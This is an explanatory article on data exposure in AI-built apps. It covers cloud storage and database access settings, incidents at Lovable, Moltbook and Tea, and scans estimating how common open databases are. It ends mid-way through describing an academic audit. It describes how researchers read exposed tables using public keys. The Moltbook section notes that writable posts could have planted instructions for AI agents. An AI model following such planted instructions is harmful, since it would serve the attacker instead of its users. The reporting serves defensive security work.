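# Public data exposure from AI-generated code: model knowledge, prompting skill and cloud default settings

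## How does a cloud file store or database become readable by anyone?

Most websites and apps keep their data on rented computers run by a company such as Amazon or Google. Developers connect to these computers over the internet to upload files or create database tables. Strangers can send requests to the same computers, and settings determine whether they get anything back. Public exposure means that those settings let anyone on the internet read or change data without logging in, even though its owner meant to keep it private.

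People were leaving file stores and databases open to the public long before language models could program. The newer worry is about applications and cloud configurations that an AI has written, sometimes for someone who never reads them. When such software leaves a database open, the cause may be a gap in the model's knowledge of safe settings, a poorly written prompt, or a service that is open by default. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of the settings and who chooses them.

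### Buckets and their three layers

The best-known cloud file store is Amazon S3 (Simple Storage Service), part of Amazon Web Services (AWS). It keeps files in buckets, which are named containers with their own access settings. The contents of a bucket are called objects, and AWS's *Creating, configuring, and working with Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* defines an object as a file plus the metadata describing it. Every object has a web address made up of the bucket's name, the region and the file's path. For example, a scan stored at `scans/0041.pdf` in a bucket named `clinic-uploads` has an address that a person could type into a browser. By default, according to AWS's *General purpose buckets overview*, a bucket's name must be unique across customers' accounts, so anyone can try a likely name and find out whether that bucket exists.

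Typing the address normally produces an error, because S3 rejects any request that nobody has explicitly allowed. AWS describes such access as "implicitly denied". Two kinds of setting can allow access, and a third can override both.

An access control list (ACL) is attached to a bucket or a single object and specifies who has which permissions. It can grant them to a particular AWS account or to a predefined group. AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview* describes a group named All Users, which includes anyone in the world, with or without an account. Another group, Authenticated Users, includes everyone with an AWS account, but a developer could easily mistake it for the app's own logged-in users. A ready-made ACL named `public-read` gives All Users read access. AWS now disables ACLs by default and recommends keeping them disabled.

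A bucket policy is a single document that sets permissions for the whole bucket. Each statement in it gives a principal (who), an action (what they may do) and a resource (which files). AWS's *Tutorial* on hosting a website from a bucket includes a policy that lets everyone (principal `"*"`) read files (action `s3:GetObject`). Listing the bucket's contents requires a separate permission, `s3:ListBucket`. If the public has only the read permission, a person needs a file's exact address to open it, but granting both permissions also lets anyone see which files the bucket contains.

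The third layer, Block Public Access, consists of four switches that restrict public access by overriding the lists and policies. Two switches apply to lists and two to policies, and in each pair one rejects new public grants while the other neutralises existing ones. An owner can set the switches for one bucket or a whole account, and S3 applies the strictest combination, so an account-wide block holds even if someone has opened an individual bucket. S3 treats a policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values, such as a named account or a reasonably narrow range of network addresses. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, the block leaves the underlying lists and policies unchanged, so a bucket with an old public policy becomes public again as soon as the block is removed.

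All four switches are now on by default for new buckets, so anyone making a new bucket public must deliberately turn off the block and then add a policy or a list. The website tutorial explains both steps, with a warning before each.

### The same bucket as text

A developer can set all this by clicking through AWS's website. Many write it down instead. Infrastructure as code means text files from which a tool creates cloud resources automatically, and Terraform, from the company HashiCorp, is a widely used tool of this kind. The files are declarative, as HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains: the author describes the end state, and Terraform works out the steps, previews the changes and then makes them. Since it is all text, a language model can write it as readily as it writes a program. Here is a private bucket in ten lines:

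```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "uploads" {
  bucket = "clinic-uploads"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "uploads" {
  bucket                  = aws_s3_bucket.uploads.id
  block_public_acls       = true
  ignore_public_acls      = true
  block_public_policy     = true
  restrict_public_buckets = true
}
```

The first line creates a bucket, referred to as uploads in the rest of the file, and the second sets its real name on AWS. After the closing brace, the next line creates a public access block, and the line after that attaches it to the bucket. The first of the four switches that follow rejects any new access list that would make something public, and the second ignores any public list that already exists. The third rejects any new public policy. If a public policy exists anyway, the fourth admits only the owner's account and AWS's own services.

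If the author stops after the third line, AWS's default for new buckets applies and the switches are on. The result should be different if the author writes the block and attaches it to the bucket but forgets the switches. Pulumi's *BucketPublicAccessBlock* (2026), which documents the same block for another infrastructure tool, lists false as the default for each of the four. A half-written block should therefore leave a bucket with less protection than no block at all.

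Aqua Security's *S3 Access block should block public ACL*, a rule for a program that scans configuration files for mistakes, gives this same empty block as its insecure example and rates the fault as high severity. That bucket is still private, because the safeguard is off but nobody has granted the public access. A study that counts scanner findings can therefore include buckets that aren't exposed.

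### Databases that the browser queries directly

In an older style of web application, the browser sends requests to a server that the developer runs, and only that server queries the database. The server's code controls who sees what. Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, and Supabase, a hosting service built on the Postgres database, let developers skip that server and have the visitor's browser query the database directly. Access control then depends entirely on rules inside the database service.

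Firebase's version of these is Security Rules, which Firebase's *Basic Security Rules* calls "the only safeguard" against malicious users. A rule pairs a location in the data with a condition. For example, `allow read, write: if false;` blocks all access from a browser, while changing the condition to `if true` lets anyone read and write the data. A developer who creates a database in the Firebase console chooses between Locked mode, which shuts everyone out, and Test mode, which lets everyone in to make development easier. Google Cloud's *Fix insecure rules* warns that if the app goes online with the test rules still in place, anyone who guesses the project's identifier can steal, alter or delete the data.

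Another rule, `if request.auth != null`, admits anyone who has logged in, and Google Cloud lists it as insecure. If an app lets anyone sign up, anyone can gain access by registering. This is not strictly public exposure, because it requires a login, but that requirement may be little comfort to the data's owner.

In a Supabase app, the code that runs in the visitor's browser contains the project's address and a public key, called the anon key in older projects and the publishable key in newer ones. Supabase's *Part Two*, an older tutorial, notes that any visitor can read the page's code and take the key. The key identifies the project and is meant to be public. Supabase's *Securing your data* describes it as safe to expose provided that access rules limit what it can reach. Another key, the secret or service role key, bypasses those rules and must never appear in a browser.

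Supabase's *Row Level Security* describes two checks that determine what the public key can reach. The first check uses grants, which determine whether a role may read, add, change or delete anything in a table. A visitor who has not logged in has the role `anon`. The second check uses row-level security policies, which determine which rows the operation applies to. Before Supabase began changing the default in 2026, a project with default settings gave `anon` all four permissions on every new table in the standard part of the database, so row-level security was in effect the only barrier. This is still true of tables that existed when the default changed, because they kept their grants.

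Row-level security is turned on or off for each table. When it is off, anyone with the public key and a grant can read the entire table. When it is on and the table has no policies, they can read nothing. A policy allows access to particular rows by adding a condition to every query. For example, the condition `auth.uid() = user_id` limits a request for all records to those that belong to the person asking. A view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, ignores row-level security by default, so it can expose rows that the table's policies would block.

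### Omission and explicit opening

Data can end up open in two quite different ways. In an omission, the code leaves a protective setting out and the provider's default decides what happens. This is a complete omission on Supabase:

```
create table patients (
  id bigint primary key,
  name text,
  diagnosis text
);
```

The code is missing the line that switches on row-level security. In a project with the old automatic grants, this lets every visitor read, change or delete the diagnoses. The lines that are there are all correct, so the app will work and a reviewer looking for a bad line will not find one.

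In an explicit opening, the code itself turns a protection off or grants access to everyone:

```
alter table patients enable row level security;
create policy "read access" on patients
  for select to anon using (true);
```

Row-level security is enabled here, so a check for that setting alone would pass. But the policy's condition is `true`, which holds for every row, so any visitor with a read grant can read the whole table.

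The result of an omission varies from one service to the next, as a comparison of the three shows.

| Service | The author writes nothing about access | The author opens the data |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, new bucket | Files stay private | Clears the block, then adds a policy with principal `"*"` |
| Firebase, new database | Private in Locked mode, open in Test mode | Writes `allow read, write: if true` |
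| Supabase, with automatic grants | Anyone with the public key can read and change the table | Adds a policy for `anon` with `using (true)` |
| Supabase, without automatic grants | The table is out of the public key's reach | Grants access to `anon`, with row-level security off or a policy of `using (true)` |

Omitting the access setting from the code is harmless in the first row but exposes the data in the third. A provider can therefore prevent exposure from omissions by changing the default, even if no model or user learns anything. A default does far less when the code explicitly makes data public, because the code overrides it. At most, the default adds a step, as the S3 block does.

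Exposure can involve both a deliberate choice and an omission. For example, a developer might choose Test mode to open the database for a week of development, then forget to close it.

### Four parties who can choose

AI tools may now generate any of these settings. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code with little or no review. App builders such as Lovable, Replit and Base44 turn a description into a hosted application, so a customer can build an app without seeing a database or knowing that there is one.

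Four parties can affect who has access to the `patients` table. The cloud provider (here Supabase) sets the default access settings for new tables. The app builder, if there is one, can supply templates, give the model standing instructions and check the result before it goes online. The model writes the SQL. The user writes the prompt, may change settings by hand, and decides whether to publish. If none of the others changes the access settings, the provider's defaults apply.

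Supabase (2026) says that when its service launched, a person reviewed each change to the database's structure and turned on row-level security for new tables. The old default was convenient as long as someone did this review. Now agents, scripts and AI platforms also create tables, and often no person reviews the change.

### The exposures of the 2010s

People have exposed data on a very large scale without AI. In June 2017 the security firm UpGuard found a bucket belonging to Deep Root Analytics, a data firm working for the Republican National Committee. AWSInsider's *AWS S3 Misconfiguration Leaks Personal Info of Nearly 200 Million Voters* (2017) reported that it held names, dates of birth, home addresses, phone numbers and voter registration details for nearly 200 million Americans. The data was open for 12 days, according to Snopes (2017), and the company took "full responsibility" but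 said it did not believe anyone had hacked its servers. Channel Futures' *Faulty AWS S3 Configuration Exposes Personal Data of 198M U.S. Voters* reported that the company's founder, Alex Lundry, dated the exposure to an update of its security settings on June 1.

The exposure of the voter files was one of many in 2017. Trend Micro's *Verizon's Internal Data Exposed on Unprotected AWS Server* (2017) reported that an outside firm had left the data of up to 14 million Verizon customers unprotected, and that data on 3 million World Wrestling Entertainment fans had also been exposed. According to Trend Micro's *Data on 123 Million US Households Exposed* (2017), the marketing firm Alteryx exposed 248 categories of information, including mortgages, on some 123 million US households. Chris Vickery, the UpGuard analyst who found the voter files, told Business Insider in *'The mother lode of all leaks'*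 that he came across such cases every day. He blamed employees who cut corners and companies that did not realise it.

New S3 buckets "always have been" private, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*. If that is right, someone must have explicitly opened the exposed ones, though news reports rarely identify the setting involved. Some were probably opened through configuration files rather than by hand. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) trace the exposure of millions of records to infrastructure templates that gave buckets overly broad permissions.

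AWS first tried to make accidental public access easier to notice. It labelled public buckets in its console, moved them to the top of the list and made an automated permission check free. According to TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security*, none of this seemed to work. In late 2018 AWS added a block on public access, which can stop a public grant from taking effect even if the person who made it hasn't noticed the warning.

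## What went wrong in the best-documented cases?

Language models played no part in the 2017 exposures. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers and journalists blamed AI for several new exposures. It is harder to establish who chose the faulty setting in these cases. A model may have written it, or a customer may have changed it by hand afterwards, but outsiders usually see only the open database.

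### Lovable and CVE-2025-48757

Lovable's applications typically keep their data in Supabase. On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at the rival app builder Replit, was examining Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. He found that he could edit the page's database query to fetch the whole table of users, including the email addresses of about 500 people. This was possible because no row-level security limited what the public key in the page's code could reach. Palmer (2025) recalls in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that he first suspected the key itself, but a public key is meant to be in the page's code.

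Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then checked other sites. They got the full list of projects from Launched, Lovable's showcase of its customers' projects, because the showcase's own database had the same fault. Their script opened each project's homepage, recorded the page's requests to outside services, and repeated each request, modified to retrieve all the data. It found 303 inadequately protected addresses, or endpoints, in 170 of the 1,645 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach other services. In April an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the flaw and showed publicly that it gave access to people's home addresses and debt amounts.

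The true share of exposed projects could be higher or lower than 10.3%. The script checked only homepages and never logged in, so it missed tables used only on other pages. But Palmer describes no step that separated private data from tables meant to be public, such as product lists. Three of the statement's six example addresses lead to functions rather than tables. Judging by their names, these functions supply keys for Google Maps, Gemini and eBay. Row-level security does not by itself control who may call a function, so some of the 303 endpoints probably had a different fault.

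Some of the 170 projects lacked row-level security, and others had it but configured it incorrectly. The formal notice sent to Lovable and Supabase in April mentions both problems. Linkable seems to have had the first problem and then the second. When Palmer tested it again on 24 May, row-level security appeared to work for a logged-in user, but a request with the login removed could read everything. Palmer could also add a record marked as paid without paying the site's fee. If row-level security had been off, a logged-in user could have read everything too, so the database probably contained a policy that explicitly let anonymous visitors in. Lovable had released a security scan a month earlier, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a policy existed, so it would have passed a table with a policy like that.

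It is less clear who made these choices. Palmer's technical notice, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), attributes the flaw to insufficient default policies in the projects that Lovable generates. In an earlier email to the company, Palmer divided the blame, suggesting that many customers did not understand row-level security and that Lovable generated insecure calls when customers connected their own Supabase projects without setting up row-level security.

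Lovable disputes the finding. The flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the version of the entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. The objection concerns who should have closed the tables and does not deny that they were open.

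There is good evidence that AI wrote most of the code in these applications, since Lovable's product generates code. The evidence is weaker that AI produced the faulty setting in any particular one of the 170, because a customer could have created a table or edited a rule directly in Supabase. Replit competes with Lovable and stood to gain from its embarrassment, but the engineer at Palantir had no such connection and found the same problem.

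### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, post and comment while people may watch. Schlicht said in a message that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, according to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2026).

Within days, researchers at the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database open. *Hacking Moltbook* recounts that they browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found the address of its Supabase project and the public key in the page's JavaScript. They then asked the database for the names and API keys of three agents, and it returned the keys. With row-level security in place, they should have received an empty list or an error.

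To find other tables in the database, the researchers requested ones that did not exist and received error messages that contained the names of real ones. Also using a second query interface, they mapped the whole structure and counted about 4.75 million exposed records. These included 1.5 million API tokens, each of which let its holder take over an agent's account, along with 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, so the exposure extended to accounts outside Moltbook.

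The number of exposed tokens makes the case sound larger than it was. Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and nothing stopped one person from registering a great many. Huamani (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli, a security researcher at Wiz, had told his agent to register a million of them. A large share of the exposed tokens may therefore have been his.

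Strangers could also change the data. After Moltbook's team blocked public read access to the most sensitive tables, Wiz was still able to edit a live post as a test. Because AI agents read these posts, an attacker could have used the same access to plant instructions for them.

Wiz traces the whole problem to a single Supabase setting, which applies to each table separately. This made the repair slow. Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook secured the tables of agents and owners at 23:29. It secured the private messages and several other tables at 00:13 and blocked the editing of posts at 00:44. Six minutes later, Wiz found three more open tables, one of which held 29,631 email addresses from people who had signed up for a forthcoming product. Moltbook secured the last of them at 01:00.

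Moltbook's data was most likely exposed because row-level security was never turned on. Wiz describes it as missing, and Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) notes that Supabase makes its data interface available by default. Combined with the permissions granted automatically at the time, this would let a stranger read and write every table, as Wiz found. However, a policy with the condition `true` would have looked much the same from outside, and Wiz did not publish the code that created the tables.

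If it was an omission, perhaps nobody chose the setting. The AI would have left out a line, Supabase's default would have taken effect, and Schlicht would not have noticed. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who found the same fault independently, told Reuters that the site had become hugely popular before anybody checked whether its database was secure.

Schlicht's statement is the most direct evidence of AI authorship in any of these cases, but it concerns a product he was promoting and doesn't identify the model or the prompts. The Associated Press describes the work slightly differently, saying that Schlicht and his agent coded the site together. Schlicht also said he had a vision for the technical architecture, so he may have decided how the site should store its data even if he wrote none of the code.

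### A login check the wrong way round

In February 2026, entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in a teaching app built on Lovable. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that Lovable had featured the app on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts from institutions such as UC Berkeley and UC Davis. Some of the users were probably minors.

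The worst fault was in the check that decides whether to answer a request. It gave full access to anonymous visitors and turned away people who had logged in. The app's own code is not public, but a check with this fault could look like this:

```
if (user.isLoggedIn) {
  return accessDenied;
}
return allRecords;
```

The intended check would have been `if (!user.isLoggedIn)`, in which the exclamation mark means "not". Without it, the program does the opposite of what was intended. According to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware ridden apps*, a person who had not logged in could view all user data, delete accounts, change credit balances and send bulk emails. The reversed check presumably governed only some of the app's functions, because an app that blocked logged-in users from everything would have been useless to them.

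The code explicitly opened the data to the public, though surely by mistake. It contained an access check, but the check let in people who had not logged in. A safer default at Supabase or Lovable would not have helped, and a scan for missing protections could have passed the app. Finding the fault required reading the check's condition or sending a request without logging in.

Khan's report and the press coverage of it connect the app to Lovable, so a model probably wrote the check. But The Next Web does not trace the faulty lines to a model, and people also reverse conditions by accident. Khan reported the problems to Lovable's support team, and the company closed the ticket without replying.

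Another exposure came from Lovable's own systems, and a security researcher made it public on 20 April 2026. The interface that serves customers' projects did not properly check who was making a request. Anyone with a free account could obtain another customer's source code and database credentials in as few as five requests, according to The Next Web. The researcher had reported the flaw on 3 March, but Lovable fixed it only for new projects. One of the older projects left open belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish non-profit, and its data included names, job titles and customer numbers from the payment service Stripe. Lovable at first called the exposure "intentional behaviour", then issued a partial apology later that day.

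Headlines about an insecure AI app builder can also refer to this kind of fault, which reveals little about generated code. The missing check was in the platform, and The Next Web gives no evidence that a model wrote that part of it. Database credentials in the source code of customers' apps may have made matters worse if they were secret keys rather than public ones, but The Next Web does not specify which they were.

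### Tea and the age of its code

Tea is an app in which women warn each other about men they have dated. In July 2025 it reached the top of Apple's App Store chart, and that same week users of the forum 4chan found that its file storage on Firebase was open to the public. 404 Media's *Women Dating Safety App 'Tea' Breached, Users' IDs Posted to 4chan* quotes a forum post: "No authentication, no nothing. It's a public bucket." Tea's users had uploaded selfies and, in the early days, identity documents to prove that they were women.

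Tea's *Update Regarding Cybersecurity Incident* reported the exposure of about 72,000 images. About 13,000 were selfies and photo identification, and the other 59,000 came from posts, comments and direct messages. Many files also included the location where the user had taken the photo, and maps of Tea's users soon circulated online.

Many people blamed vibe coding for the Tea app breach. By 12 August, Bloomberg Law had covered the allegation in *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025), an analysis of the legal claims against the company. In *Vibe coding and the Tea app breach* (2025), the security vendor Barracuda uses the case to warn against vibe coding but concedes that nobody knows whether Tea's app was built that way. It describes a founder without technical training who outsourced the work.

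The dates count heavily against the allegation. Tea said the images were in an old storage system, which it had failed to move to its newer one, and came from before 24 February 2024. Simon Willison, a British software developer who writes about AI, concluded in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak* that vibe coding was not to blame, because at that time it was nowhere near good enough to build such a system. He shares the general worry about careless vibe coding, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

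Reporting on the company's history supports him. 404 Media's *How Tea's Founder Convinced Millions of Women to Spill Their Secrets* reports that the company dates from 2022 and that in March 2023 the founder's then fiancée told a possible partner that they had "an app ready to go". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" almost two years later, in February 2025.

The dates make it very unlikely that a model built the storage system from a description, but they don't rule out all help from AI. They are the dates of the images and the app, and someone could have changed the storage rules later. Programmers in 2022 could also use AI tools that completed lines of code.

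They also apply only to the first of three exposures. Days later, the researcher Kasra Rahjerdi found a second open database, with more than a million private messages. 404 Media's *A Second Tea Breach Reveals Users’ DMs About Abortions and Cheating* reports that some were only a week old, although Tea had said the affected data was from years before. Tea's users could open this database with their own API keys, according to SC Media's *More Tea app user info spilled in new leak*. That suggests a rule that checked whether someone was a user but not whose messages they were requesting, much like the Firebase rule that admits anyone who has logged in. The oldest messages dated from 2023, so this system may be as old as the first.

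The third exposure affected people Tea paid to promote the app. Anyone could see their names, phone numbers and payments by adding `/admin` to a web address. Nothing in the reports connects AI to either of the later exposures.

It is not known who opened the first storage system to the public, or why. Someone working for Tea probably chose Test mode or wrote an open rule, but in its statement Tea mentioned only the failure to move the old files.

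### What the cases have in common, and what separates them

| Case | What strangers could reach | Faulty setting | Type of fault | Evidence that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable apps, 2025 | Names, payment details and API keys, across 170 apps | Row-level security missing or wrong | Both omissions and explicit openings | Good for the apps, weaker for each setting |
| Moltbook, 2026 | 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses, private messages | Row-level security missing | Probably an omission | The founder's own statement |
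| Teaching app, 2026 | 18,697 user records | Login check reversed | Explicit opening | Built on Lovable, faulty lines not traced |
| Tea's image storage, 2025 | 72,000 images | Firebase storage open to everyone | Unknown | None, and the dates point to people |

In all four cases, outsiders found the fault without breaking any protection. They sent the kind of request that the app sends, but without a login or with a few words changed. The owners could easily miss the fault because an app with an open database looks normal to someone using it as intended. A single request from a logged-out browser would have revealed most of these faults before launch.

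The cases differ in what could have prevented them. If Supabase had closed new tables to the public key, Moltbook's missing line would probably have broken the app, and someone would have had to fix it. The same change would have protected some of the 170 Lovable projects, though Palmer's figures do not separate those with no row-level security from those with bad rules. It would not have protected the teaching app.

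Proof that a model wrote the code is not enough to blame AI for any one of these exposures, because a single case cannot show that a person doing the same job would have kept the data private. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, called Moltbook's flaw a classic byproduct of vibe coding, but developers were making very similar mistakes before vibe coding had a name. Willison (2024), in *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability*, describes a scan that found over 124 million unprotected Firebase records across 900 applications, including 20 million passwords. Only 24% of the owners the researchers contacted fixed the problem. Those apps date from March 2024 or earlier, so Willison's argument about Tea applies to them too.

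Better records could at least show who wrote a setting. A project's change history shows when a rule first appeared, and the saved conversation with the AI shows whether the customer asked for it. Lovable keeps such conversations, and its own interface exposed them, along with other data, in 2026. None of the published accounts of these cases uses such conversations to explain how the faulty setting got there.

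## How common are such exposures among AI-built applications?

Well-known cases cannot show how often AI-built applications expose data, because applications that keep their data private do not make the news. Security firms have tried to measure the frequency by testing thousands of applications and calculating the share that fail. The published rates run from about 1% to 98%, mainly because the firms count different faults and divide by different totals.

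### Data that loads for every visitor

Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, carried out one of the largest scans with the German newspaper Handelsblatt. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Lovable-Apps* that the researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. They examined the 34,545 that keep their data in Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in, as soon as the page opened. The records included email addresses on 7,403 sites.

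Among the projects that use Supabase, 71% sent some records to anonymous visitors and 21% sent records with email addresses. The projects that sent email addresses make up only 4.7% of all 159,041 projects. That would be the overall rate only if the other 124,496 projects were all safe, and Crissy Field did not examine them. Some may store no data, while others may use a different database with its own faults. For a Lovable project that uses Supabase, 21% is the more relevant number.

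The 71% includes many sites that work as their owners intended. An online shop has to show its products before anyone logs in, so its product table needs a `using (true)` policy. The same policy on a table of patients would publish their diagnoses. A program that only checks whether records come back gets the same result from both tables, and only a person who knows what the data is for can tell them apart. A page can also load more than it displays. For example, a page of customer reviews might show only first names but fetch each reviewer's email address too.

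Looking for email addresses excludes most product catalogues, but Crissy Field warns that some of the addresses are public contact details or test data, so it does not present them as confirmed leaks. The search would also miss a table of private messages that contained no email addresses. The researchers did not download whole databases, so the affected ones may contain more than they saw.

Some of the data they found was clearly private, including more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, over 200,000 chat messages, and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers.

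News coverage of the scan used both counts. Dobler's *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen* (2026) gives the 7,403 sites with email addresses, whereas MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) describes all 24,664 as open databases, which would make the problem seem more than three times as large.

### Asking for a table that should be private

Researchers can also avoid the catalogue problem by requesting a table that should hardly ever be public. UpGuard, the firm that found the American voter files in 2017, did this in a scan published on 23 September 2026. It compiled a list of about 300,000 websites that use Supabase. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, the list came from BuiltWith, which records the technologies websites use, and the Chrome UX Report, Google's data on how sites perform for Chrome users.

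UpGuard then looked in each site's code for the project's address and public key and used them to request a table called `users`. If there was no such table, the database sometimes suggested the name of another (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*). UpGuard found 16,326 databases with readable tables (about 5.4% of the sites), of which 9,104 (about 3% of the sites) appeared to hold personal data.

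The researchers mostly judged the databases' contents by their column names, to avoid downloading strangers' data. A column called `email` shows what a table is for, but the table may contain only a developer's test entries. They checked several databases more closely and found real people's data. A service for creators of adult content exposed records on 65,467 users, including details from identity documents, and more than 100,000 private messages. A parking company exposed the phone numbers, number plates and visits of over 100,000 customers. A firm that helps people move to Canada had stored 884 passwords as plain text.

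The true share of open databases could well be higher than 5.4%. A site whose customer records are in a table called `profiles` would pass the test unless the database suggested that name. An empty reply is also hard to interpret, because Supabase may return one whether a rule hides every row or the table is empty.

UpGuard's scan covers websites that use Supabase, whether or not AI wrote them. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that the researchers blame applications designed by AI coding agents. Antipov more cautiously describes faulty settings in a group of applications that includes AI-assisted ones. Neither describes checking whether AI built each site, so the 5.4% is a rate for Supabase sites in general, not for AI-built ones.

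Crissy Field's 21% is about seven times UpGuard's 3%, although both tested Supabase sites for personal data. Lovable's projects may be much more likely to expose such data than the average Supabase site. The difference in methods could also produce a large gap on its own, because Crissy Field could count an email address in any table a page loaded, while UpGuard had to guess a table's name.

### Apps that open without a login

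An application can also expose data when its database rules work as intended. For example, if an employee builds a sales dashboard and publishes it without a login page, anyone who finds the address can see the same data as the employee.

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli security firm RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and the web-hosting company Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* reports that the exposed data included medical records and internal business documents.

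The 1.3% is the share of public apps that contained sensitive data. All 380,000 assets were already public, as most websites should be, and the total leaves out every app that its owner had successfully kept private. Calculating how often apps meant to be private leak would require a count of the apps whose owners wanted privacy, which nobody has.

The companies did not dispute that the apps were public. According to Index.vn's *Vibe coding crisis about 5000 AI generated apps expose data online*, which summarises a WIRED article, three of them objected that RedAccess had given them too little information or time to respond, and Netlify did not reply. On some of these services, apps are public unless the user changes a setting, so an employee may have published an app without choosing to.

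In November 2026 the security firm Claroc found 35,578 apps made with the Grok chatbot's Build mode that opened without a login. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that many were harmless, but one contained a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care.

### Why the rates differ so much

The definition of a flaw can change the result more than the choice of applications. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws* (2026) covers Supabase applications made with Lovable, Replit and three similar tools. The 98% in its title includes applications with any flaw. Only 173 of the applications (16%) had a critical flaw, and 39 (3.6%) had fully readable tables. More than half of the 6,185 findings were low severity or informational. Such scanners often check for problems like an expiring security certificate,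 which deserves attention but does not let a stranger read a database.

| Scan | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiotic Security | Any flaw | 1,072 AI-built apps on Supabase | 98% |
| Crissy Field | Records sent without a login | 34,545 Lovable projects on Supabase | 71% |
| Crissy Field | Such records with email addresses | 34,545 Lovable projects on Supabase | 21% |
| Symbiotic Security | A critical flaw | 1,072 AI-built apps on Supabase | 16% |
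| Palmer, 2025 | A poorly protected address | 1,645 Lovable projects | 10.3% |
| UpGuard | A readable table | About 300,000 sites on Supabase | 5.4% |
| Crissy Field | Records with email addresses | 159,041 Lovable projects | 4.7% |
| Symbiotic Security | Fully readable tables | 1,072 AI-built apps on Supabase | 3.6% |
| UpGuard | A readable table, apparently with personal data | About 300,000 sites on Supabase | 3% |
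| RedAccess | Sensitive corporate data | 380,000 public assets | 1.3% |

For AI-built applications on Supabase, the most useful rows are the ones for readable tables or personal data, which range from about 3% to 21%. The highest figure includes some addresses that are public on purpose, and the lowest comes from a test that missed tables with unexpected names, so the real rate of exposed private data is probably between the two. There is much less evidence about AI-built applications that use other databases.

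Some published figures cannot go in the table. OffSeq's *How we found +2k vulns, 400+ secrets and 175 PII instances* reports that the security company Escape found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities and 175 instances of personal data in applications from AI platforms. These are counts of faults rather than applications, and a single application can have dozens. One in Symbiotic Security's scan had 30. Goldstein's *Is Lovable Actually Secure?* reports that 89% of 50 Lovable apps had no row-level security, but 89% of 50 is 44.5, so the percentage and the sample size cannot both be exact. Goldstein also examined the apps' code repositories, which may not show settings that the owner later changed in Supabase itself.

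None of the firms took a random sample of all AI-built applications. CommunityOne's *50M Projects Built on Lovable* gives Lovable's own count of 50 million projects, so even Crissy Field's 159,041 are about 0.3% of the total. Many of the rest may never have gone online. Common Crawl contains only the pages its software happened to reach, and Crissy Field says its sample does not represent all Lovable apps. Palmer's list came from a showcase of customers' projects, and Symbiotic Security found its sites through 2,052 searches.

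It is hard to know whether this selection makes exposures look more or less common than they are. A popular site has more private data to lose, but its owner also has more reason to check the settings. An abandoned prototype may be open to anyone but contain nothing. Testing more applications from the same sources would not help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias.

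Most of these firms also earn money from the fear of exposure. Crissy Field sells security reviews, and Abbi Labs quotes UpGuard's 16,326 databases on a page that invites visitors to scan their own app. Another researcher could check the counts by sending the same requests, so this incentive is not a good reason to think they are false. But it does affect which result goes in the title, and Symbiotic Security chose its 98% figure though its 3.6% figure describes public exposure far better. The app builders have the opposite incentive, to describe open data as the customer's choice.

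### What an audit of the source code found

An academic study, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), avoids some of these problems because the researchers read the applications' code as well as testing them from outside. They first established that AI had written the applications, whereas in most of the scans this was inferred from the platform.

The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for traces of two tools. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaves a folder named `.claude`, and Lovable adds a line to the web page naming itself as the author. The search produced 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after the researchers removed tutorials, very small projects and others that people were unlikely to use. They then checked each project's history of saved changes, or commits, which can carry labels such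 as "Generated with Claude Code". They kept the 9,041 projects in which AI had made the first commit, at least 90% of all commits, and at least 90% of the lines of code.

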